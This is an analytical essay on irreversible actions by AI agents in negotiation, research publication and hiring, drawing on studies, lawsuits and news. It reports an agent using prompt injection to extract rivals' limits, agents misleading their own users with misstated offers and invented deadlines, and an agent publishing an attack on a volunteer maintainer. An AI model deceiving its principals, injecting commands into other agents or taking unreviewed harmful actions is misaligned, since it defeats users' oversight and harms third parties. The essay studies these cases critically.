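An agent's user can rehearse a negotiation against another copy of the same model as often as they like. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) organised a competition around such rehearsals. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then tested their agents on an unseen negotiation over a used table.

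In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent in three invented cases: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the chair sale, the two sides could only divide a fixed amount. The other two cases involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions across them. The first version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, gives the published version's total as more than 180,000.

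Agents whose instructions emphasised friendliness and sympathy reached deals more often but got less from each deal than agents with more forceful instructions. According to Walsh, the forceful agents were more likely to end in an impasse. This resembles Schelling's trade-off between a good price and the risk of no deal, though the agents had only firm language, with no bet or law to prevent them from giving way. Their instructions explicitly allowed them to walk away.

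In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave them. The results may differ because the competition's participants wrote and tested whole strategies, whereas Anthropic's employees stated a preference in a short interview. Project Deal was also much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect.

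The agent that got the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the models reading them would obey. It made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. A person would probably have recognised the trick. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the other agents' ratings of dealing with it placed it in the bottom 4% of the field, so it didn't win overall.

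The overall winner planned its goals, limits and possible concessions step by step before making an offer. It also had safeguards against revealing this plan, and it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. A company could test its agent for leaks in the same way before using it with real suppliers. Such a test costs almost nothing, while a supplier that learns the company's limit can use it in every later negotiation.

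### What simulated deals leave out

Low ratings were the only penalty for deceiving another agent in the competition. In a real market, the victim could refuse to deal again, warn others or sue. These penalties matter because agents in simulations are often dishonest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested bargaining in which one side knew more than the other. The better-informed agents were systematically dishonest and the others were mildly credulous, but the dishonest agents didn't get better deals. If the deals had been binding, lying could have left them worse off, because a court may cancel a contract obtained by misrepresentation.

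Simulations also fix in advance what each side wants. A formula gives the value of every outcome, so an agent can't win the negotiation but buy a snowboard that its user doesn't need. The simulation ends when the agents accept a deal, so nobody has to deliver the goods. A real contract can still go wrong after that, for example if a chair arrives broken or the buyer has no money.

How the two sides split the gains in a simulation may not carry over to real deals either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared nine models in 2,160 simulated supply-chain negotiations, with instructions that explained the structure of the game but not the best strategy. According to the paper, each side's share reflects how the models behaved under those instructions, not their inherent tendencies. A firm that writes different instructions could get different results from the same model.

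Most importantly for Schelling's argument, simulations like these don't test whether a commitment will hold. An agent can claim that it can't pay more than 65 and then pay 80 with no consequence for its user. To test the bound buyer, researchers would have to add a forfeit for exceeding the limit and let the other side verify it. Even then, the experiment would show how agents respond to stated rules, not whether a real user would find a way out of the commitment.

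Field evidence from 2026 is still limited. Project Deal is the clearest example of agents on both sides trading real goods, and its participants were volunteers from one company. There is more commercial experience with agents that bargain with people.

### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and its buyers can't negotiate properly with all of them. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough buyers would have cost more than the better terms were worth. Walmart turned to a chatbot from Pactum. Fortune (2021) described Pactum's early work for the retailer.

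The pilot took place in Canada and covered goods that Walmart doesn't resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to the supply-chain association ASCM. Walmart invited 100 suppliers, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them in an average of 11 days. The target was 20%. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* gives later figures from a company press release: a success rate of 68% and an average saving of 3%.

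These figures measure what Walmart gained. Part of that gain may be the suppliers' loss, because longer payment terms make them wait longer for their money. The published results also don't compare the chatbot with a human buyer negotiating with the same suppliers. That comparison may not matter much to Walmart, since without the chatbot there would often have been no negotiation.

Schelling's theory suggests that Walmart's size gives its chatbot an advantage. A union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the rest, which a single employer can't say. Walmart's chatbot similarly deals with thousands of suppliers under the same limits. A small supplier can believe that the chatbot won't make an exception for it, because Walmart would then have to decide whether to do the same for the others. The published results don't show how much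 of the saving came from this advantage.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes the contracts that AI systems negotiate for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as real and binding. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, reports that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, a human expert approves the final agreement.

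That division makes sense if the terms of a routine order are narrow and the company can correct them in the next order. A poor price on one shipment of paper towels costs little, whereas a shipping contract can fix prices and capacity for much longer. A company can also set limits on price, quantity and duration in software, so that the agent can't accept terms beyond them.

### Approval that depends on the agent's account

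Human approval protects a user only if the user knows what they are approving. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked alone from written preferences with agents that could consult a user and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The study ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models, and another language model played the user.

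Agents with an active user obtained 13.7% more on average. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user gave real guidance at the start and stock replies afterwards, the gain was about half as large, at 7.0%. The improvement therefore came from what users told their agents, not from the requirement to ask for consent.

The agents also made inaccurate statements to the other side, applied false pressure or offered terms outside the negotiation about twice as often when a user was present. In 14.3% of games they misled or unfairly pressured their own user. One told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit. This behaviour was unrelated to how good a deal they got, so a company that checks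 only prices wouldn't detect it.

The simulated users in Pan and colleagues' experiment could read their own agent's messages but not the exchange between the two agents. A user who consented to the $52 would have been approving an offer that didn't exist. A real person might have asked more questions, but would still have had to rely on the agent for the price. Software could avoid this error by showing the user the offer, copied directly from the other side's message, next to the accept button.

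## Publication: papers and posts produced by AI systems

A company can cancel a contract if the other party agrees, but nobody can cancel a publication, because its author doesn't know who has read it. The sender of a private message at least knows where to send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts both publications and private messages in class R4.

An agent can draft, check and rewrite a paper as often as its user likes before publishing it. The main reasons for writing a paper are to show who had a result first, to let other researchers build on it, and to let strangers look for its mistakes. These all require letting strangers read the paper, which is an irreversible action.

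### Patents and priority

Patent law sets an exact date for the point of commitment. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, an invention is new only if it was not available to the public, even through the inventor's own paper, before the day the application is filed. If a company's agent posts the recipe for a new protein mixture on Monday and the company files on Tuesday, the company can no longer patent in Europe what the post disclosed, even if it deleted the post on Monday evening. The Convention excuses a few disclosures made in the six months before filing, such as those that result from an evident abuse of the inventor's rights.

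American law is more lenient, giving inventors one year after their own disclosure to file. Someone who publishes too early can therefore still get an American patent, though competitors can read the paper in the meantime. These rules matter more for laboratory results than for theorems, because under the Convention mathematical methods as such are not inventions.

Mathematicians care more about priority, or credit for being first, which rewards publishing early. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a call that an internal model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not yet published the proof, while two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had posted preprints that anyone could check by computer. They alleged that OpenAI had used their data and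 ideas, which OpenAI denied.

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He thinks mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. Revealing a research idea, like revealing a buyer's limit, can't be undone, because nobody can make a rival forget it.

### The 722 manuscripts

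On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published on GitHub 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can run the model.

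The model wrote the papers, but people at OpenAI decided to release them. They described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal check could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42% of the main results have such a check. If each family has one main result, about 215 main results have no formal check.

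The formal checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model rewrites the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof in Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI could run this check privately as many times as it liked before publishing a paper. Because publishing adds nothing to the check, this is the independent learning that Fisher and Hanemann describe, where waiting is worthwhile. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, took a similar view, saying that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

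The first serious error appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, and it revised fourteen more. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the repository now lists 719 manuscripts. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only the problems found by then.

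Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* includes OpenAI's statement that it found the issues in an internal audit, but Infobae later reported that outside experts found them. If the audit did find the error, running it a few days earlier would have kept all three papers out of the release.

### What a formal check can miss

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. A person still has to compare the two, and people often get this wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers. They also found that seven other papers had left out an assumption,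 usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

The same study reports 511 merged corrections in FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, or 14% if each correction concerned a different statement. Neither figure measures the error rate in OpenAI's files, which other people have had little time to inspect. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and recorded a formal version of the main result for 19. Xie didn't run the Lean code, and the repository's own catalogue lists the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked".

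A formal check also can't show whose idea a proof uses. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that the company released in August, all with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

The August release was in effect a small trial of only ten results, and it exposed a fault that Lean could not have detected. It is less clear whether OpenAI learned much from it. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the October papers he looked at gave better credit to other authors, but Xie lists rediscovery without citation among the recurring patterns in the 38 families.

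### What mathematicians have found since

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal check. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the proofs that haven't been formalised.

Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor.

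If a specialist needs a week to check one manuscript, checking 722 manuscripts takes nearly fourteen years of work. OpenAI passed most of that work to people who hadn't asked for it. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics complained about this. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results, which should help people understand them, but people can't recover the hours they spend on a proof that turns out to be wrong.

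Software can take over some of the checking. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, in which one agent suggests possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. In all eleven OpenAI preprints that Liu's group tested, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. However, the group built the tool, and eleven papers are a small part of the release. A mistake in a proof can be anything from a slip that can be fixed in one line to a gap that can't be repaired, so the count doesn't show whether any of the eleven results is false.

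Other people have already begun to build on the manuscripts. One manuscript proves a limit on what small logic circuits with three layers of gates can compute. In a separate paper, Xie uses a lemma from it to derive a similar limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. If the lemma is wrong, OpenAI can correct its own manuscript but not Xie's theorem. Xie also points out that a lemma can remain valid even if the theorem it was used to prove fails.

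OpenAI had a reason not to wait for all of these checks. One of the October papers claims a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Liu, Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved the full hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. If that proof holds, OpenAI would have had little left to claim if it had held its paper back until December. Alpöge also worked in a different order, releasing the proof as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with only a short explanatory note, so a computer can check the argument before people understand it.

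### A submission that Sakana could withdraw

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had papers by its AI system peer-reviewed without publishing them. The system, The AI Scientist, proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana had agreed with the organisers that it would withdraw any of the three that were accepted. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

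One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed.

The arrangement resembles Microsoft's recall between organisations, because Sakana needed another party's cooperation and had its permission in advance. It also kept at least one mistake out of the literature. Sakana's own review found that the paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 textbook rather than to the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. Some effects were still irreversible, since the reviewers had spent their time and Sakana posted the papers online itself.

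The scores are modest evidence of the system's ability. Sakana's staff chose the three papers from a larger set of outputs, workshops accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The project itself did enter the permanent record in March 2026, when *Nature* published its developers' paper about the system.

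Without an arrangement like Sakana's, readers have to check the work after publication, often without the materials they need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a result. The same share reported any method for checking that a result was new.

### An agent's post about a volunteer

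In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The fullest account is his own, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change to make the library faster, in response to a task that the maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. Everything up to this point was reversible, since a maintainer can reopen a closed proposal with one click. The agent then wrote a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping, and replied to him with a link to it (Willison, 2026).

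Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The person running the agent later contacted him anonymously and said they had neither told the agent to write the post nor read it before it was published. Shambaugh reports this in a follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, but outsiders can't confirm it. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people have posed as AI agents elsewhere. If the claim is true, the agent took the irreversible step of publishing on its own, and a person who read the draft could easily have stopped it.

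The agent soon published a second post admitting it had gone too far. But 404 Media had quoted part of the first post, so deleting the blog would no longer remove the accusation from the web. Shambaugh also worried about later readers, including AI systems that an employer might ask to look him up. His own account probably helped his reputation more than deletion could have, because it gave readers the context that the attack left out, but it also spread the accusation to many more people.

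In the one clear removal in the affair, Ars Technica pulled an article about the dispute after publishing it with quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. That stopped new readers from finding the false quotes on its site, but couldn't correct what earlier readers believed.

### How well retraction works

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online and marks it as unreliable, so retraction compensates for publication without undoing it. OpenAI similarly publishes corrections to its manuscripts as new versions, keeps the old versions public, and attaches a note to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap in the proof.

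Retraction reduces the use of bad papers. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar unretracted papers. Citations to the retracted papers fell immediately after retraction and stayed low for years.

Authors who cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) covers 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Hsiao and Schneider found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other citations may be harmless, because an author can cite a part of the paper that the error doesn't affect, or may have finished writing before the retraction. But the study also found that authors described the papers in much the same way before and after retraction.

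Researchers can keep citing a paper for years after its retraction. In 2005 a medical journal published a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which it retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of the trial for eleven years after the retraction. Of 112 later papers whose citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in detail.

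The warning also tends to come after most people have stopped paying attention. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked news coverage, social media and other online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers. By the time a paper was retracted, discussion of its findings had mostly ended, and what remained was largely about the retraction. OpenAI withdrew its three papers after a day, much faster than journals usually do, so fewer people had time to rely on them.

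AI systems that read the literature could in principle avoid retracted papers better than people do, since an agent can check every reference against a list such as the Retraction Watch Database, which has more than 66,000 entries. But Retraction Watch (2025) reported a study that found AI systems unreliable at identifying retracted papers. Using the database should help with papers that journals have retracted. OpenAI's proofs are manuscripts on GitHub, with no journal to issue a notice, so an agent that relies on one has to check that it is still in the repository.

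## Hiring: automated interviews and rejections

Hiring requires irreversible actions, and most of these are rejections. A company with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away, and some of them will have taken other work before it could change its mind. An employer that rejects a good applicant by mistake usually doesn't correct the mistake, because it never finds out.

Software can do a lot of the work that comes before a hiring decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with a field experiment in which an AI system interviewed applicants for real jobs.

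### An experiment in the Philippines

The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs are entry-level and pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 of these to be interviewed by an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 by a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

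Anna interviewed applicants by phone, using the same guide as the recruiters. The guide covers up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and past jobs. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, regardless of whether Anna or a recruiter had done the interview.

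| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants whom Anna interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to still be working there a month later. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also surprised the company's recruiters, 48% of whom had predicted lower retention and only 13% higher retention.

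Of the people who started work, about 82% were still there after a month in both groups, so the AI interviews led to more starts but not to longer stays. The paper's 6% gain in retention covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up, although Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes it as a gain among people who had started. A month is a short time to judge an employee. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

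Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews led to more offers because they gathered more useful information. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and human recruiters were much more likely to cut an interview short when an applicant failed some requirement. But recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged and had taken no part in the AI ones, which could also explain the extra offers. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores (2.01 out of 3, against 1.90), although those applicants did slightly worse on the English test. Perhaps recruiters are more generous to people they haven't spoken to. Testing this would require some recruiters to judge interviews that their colleagues had conducted.

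### What applicants thought, and what slowed down

Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the AI, Anna. Convenience probably explains much of this, since Anna could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. Applicants who chose Anna had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so a company that offers the choice may find that the two groups differ in quality.

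In a survey, applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed it, and the 6% is about twenty people.

In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and in 7% the system failed. A company can recover from either if someone notices and a recruiter calls the applicant back.

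Among people hired after a remote interview, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days when the AI interviewer, Anna, had done the interview and 2.6 days when a recruiter had. The whole process took 22 days with Anna and 19 with a recruiter. The delay came after the interview, while applications waited for people to read the results and decide.

All of this evidence comes from one company filling one kind of job. Jabarian cautions that voice agents are probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and after the study ended Jabarian became its Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory position. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a fluent interview can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

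### Offers and rejections

Before deciding on an applicant, an employer can repeat nearly every step. It can call the applicant again, rescore the transcript or ask another recruiter to read it, and each of these takes a few minutes. The decision commits the employer, but an offer does so in a very different way from a rejection.

Employers find out quickly when they have made a bad offer. At PSG, more than a quarter of the people who accepted an offer never started, and the company knew who they were. An employer can also dismiss an unsuitable worker. Dismissal costs money, and the worker may have left another job to come, so the employer compensates for the mistake without undoing it. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, a bad offer is usually class R2.

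A rejection is harder to repair. The employer can write again a week later, but whether the applicant is still available depends on other employers. Jabarian and Henkel describe recruiters racing to reach qualified people who have applied to several companies at once. Most rejections are therefore in class R3 at best, or R4 if the applicant has taken another job. Applicants can sometimes apply again, but the employer may have filled the original job by then. About 8% of applicants in the experiment applied more than once.

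Many rejections involve no visible act. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens only the top 150. Once the recruiter fills the vacancies from those 150, the other 850 applicants have no chance, though nobody has sent them anything. A rule that makes an agent ask before sending a rejection email would miss these cases, because the ranking, which looked like harmless sorting, had already determined the outcome.

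Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) note in *Hiring as Exploration* that algorithms still rarely make final hiring decisions. But they also cite a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94% used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. For a candidate who is filtered out, that is the final decision. PSG also used such a filter, which scored remote applicants on how much detail they gave in their first form and screened out those below a threshold before any interview.

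### A thousand applicants, a hundred hired

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company and it hires 100. Its screening software marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Two hundred applicants have such a gap, and the company hires none of them. Of the 100 it hires, 80 do well.

The rule is sensible if none of the 200 rejected applicants would have done well, but it is a serious error if 180 of them would have, since the company would then have turned away a better group than the one it hired. Its records would be the same in either case, showing 100 employees, none with a gap, and 80 successes. No statistical analysis of those records can show whether the rule is right, because they contain no information about how the rejected applicants would have performed.

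An employer can more easily correct the opposite mistake, hiring people it should have rejected. If the software overrated applicants who play squash, the company would hire them, watch them fail and have a reason to change the rule. An employer doesn't get this evidence about people it wrongly rejected, because it never sees them work.

This is called the selective labels problem, where labels are the known outcomes a model learns from. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so past decisions determine which outcomes can be used to test a better rule. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives hiring as another example. The problem also occurs in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems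 in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing a credit model on approved borrowers gave misleading estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that statistical methods for correcting unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. A common method gives extra weight to people in the sample who resemble those missing from it. In the example, the company has no employees with a gap in their work history, so there is nobody to give extra weight to.

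Retraining fails for the same reason. The company never gets data on the applicants it rejected, so for this error Christiano's retraining delay *k* never ends. The company can retrain its model every month on the people it hired. The model may learn from the 20 who did badly, and the success rate may rise from 80% to 85%. The company will think the screening has improved, but next year the model will reject another 200 people with a gap.

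### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

The company in the example can get the missing information only by acting, just as an oil company can find oil only by drilling. Hiring ten of the 200 people on a trial basis would be enough to test the rule, because about nine would do well if the rule is wrong and none would if it is right. In the worst case, the company would make ten bad hires, and it could let them go.

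Li and colleagues studied first-round interviews, which are a cheaper way to test applicants than hiring them. Using past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, they compared two models with the company's recruiters. The first model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The second added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of the prediction. If two applicants each have a predicted chance of 30%, but the estimate could be off by 5 points for one and 20 points for the other, the second model scores them at 35% and 50% and picks the applicant with the less certain estimate. Both models learned from the outcomes of the applicants they picked.

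| Who chose the interviewees | Share later hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without a bonus for uncertainty | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The first model's choices look slightly better on the company's own measure, but it would have interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. Even with new data, it kept selecting familiar kinds of applicants because its selection rule gave no weight to what an interview could add to that data. The second model's hiring rate was about five points lower, but its choices provided much more information about people the company rarely interviewed.

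These hiring rates are estimates. Li and colleagues had to infer whether applicants who weren't interviewed would have been hired, based on similar applicants who were interviewed. That is reasonable if recruiters knew little beyond the application, and they hadn't met any of the applicants at this stage. A bigger limitation is that the study counts an applicant as a success if the company hired them. If the company's interviewers are prejudiced, a model that predicts their decisions will learn the prejudice. Higher model scores also seemed to correlate with better job ratings and promotions, but Li and colleagues could check this only for a small group of employees.

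Disagreement between recruiters can reveal some of the same information at no extra cost. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so lenient recruiters interviewed people whom strict ones would have turned away. Applicants who got past the strict recruiters were no better than the rest. Chen, Li and Mao use this kind of variation to work out what the data can show about a screening rule, though they consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. A company that replaces forty recruiters with one model loses this variation, because the model applies the same rule, with the same error, to every applicant.

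### Which decisions the law leaves to a person

| Rule | What it leaves to a person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, rules for hiring systems | Oversight of the system, with the power to override it | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal, but not hiring | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
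| American discrimination law, tested in *Mobley v. Workday* | No particular decision | Case still in progress in June 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring that a person decide whether to reject an applicant. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision significantly affects them, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. But a company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for entering into a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contractual necessity or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to step in and can contest the result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them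 automatically to make a shortlist. So the article can permit fully automated rejections when there are very many applications, which is when employers most want them, provided that rejected applicants can reach a person afterwards.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning probably covers a vendor's score for job applicants. If so, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having a person send out rejections based on the score.

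The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its makers will have to design it so that people can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. Employers will have to put trained people with real authority in charge of it and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties don't require a person to make each decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only in remote biometric identification, not in hiring. The duties for hiring systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them by sixteen months.

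Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result from the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

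Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The version he signed therefore protects people who already have the job. Decisions about them are easier to corroborate, since a manager can review months of work before dismissing someone but has little more than a form when rejecting an applicant.

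American discrimination law applies to hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black and disabled man in his forties, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California. He alleges that its screening tools, which many employers use, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

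Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was over whether they could sue it. The court decided that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of the employers, meaning someone who legally acts for another, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and under this ruling the company that supplies the software may be responsible too.

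In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect applicants from practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm older people, HR Dive reports. In June Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday’s AI* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

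A lawsuit of this kind avoids part of the selective labels problem, because a plaintiff can show that a tool rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones without knowing how the rejected people would have performed. The comparison only works for groups that the law protects and that somebody has counted. It would not help the 200 people with a gap in their work history unless most of them also belonged to such a group.

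### When reviewers follow the machine

The usual objection to laws that require a person to take part is that reviewers approve whatever the software suggests, so they add nothing to the decision. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Time pressure probably makes this worse. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

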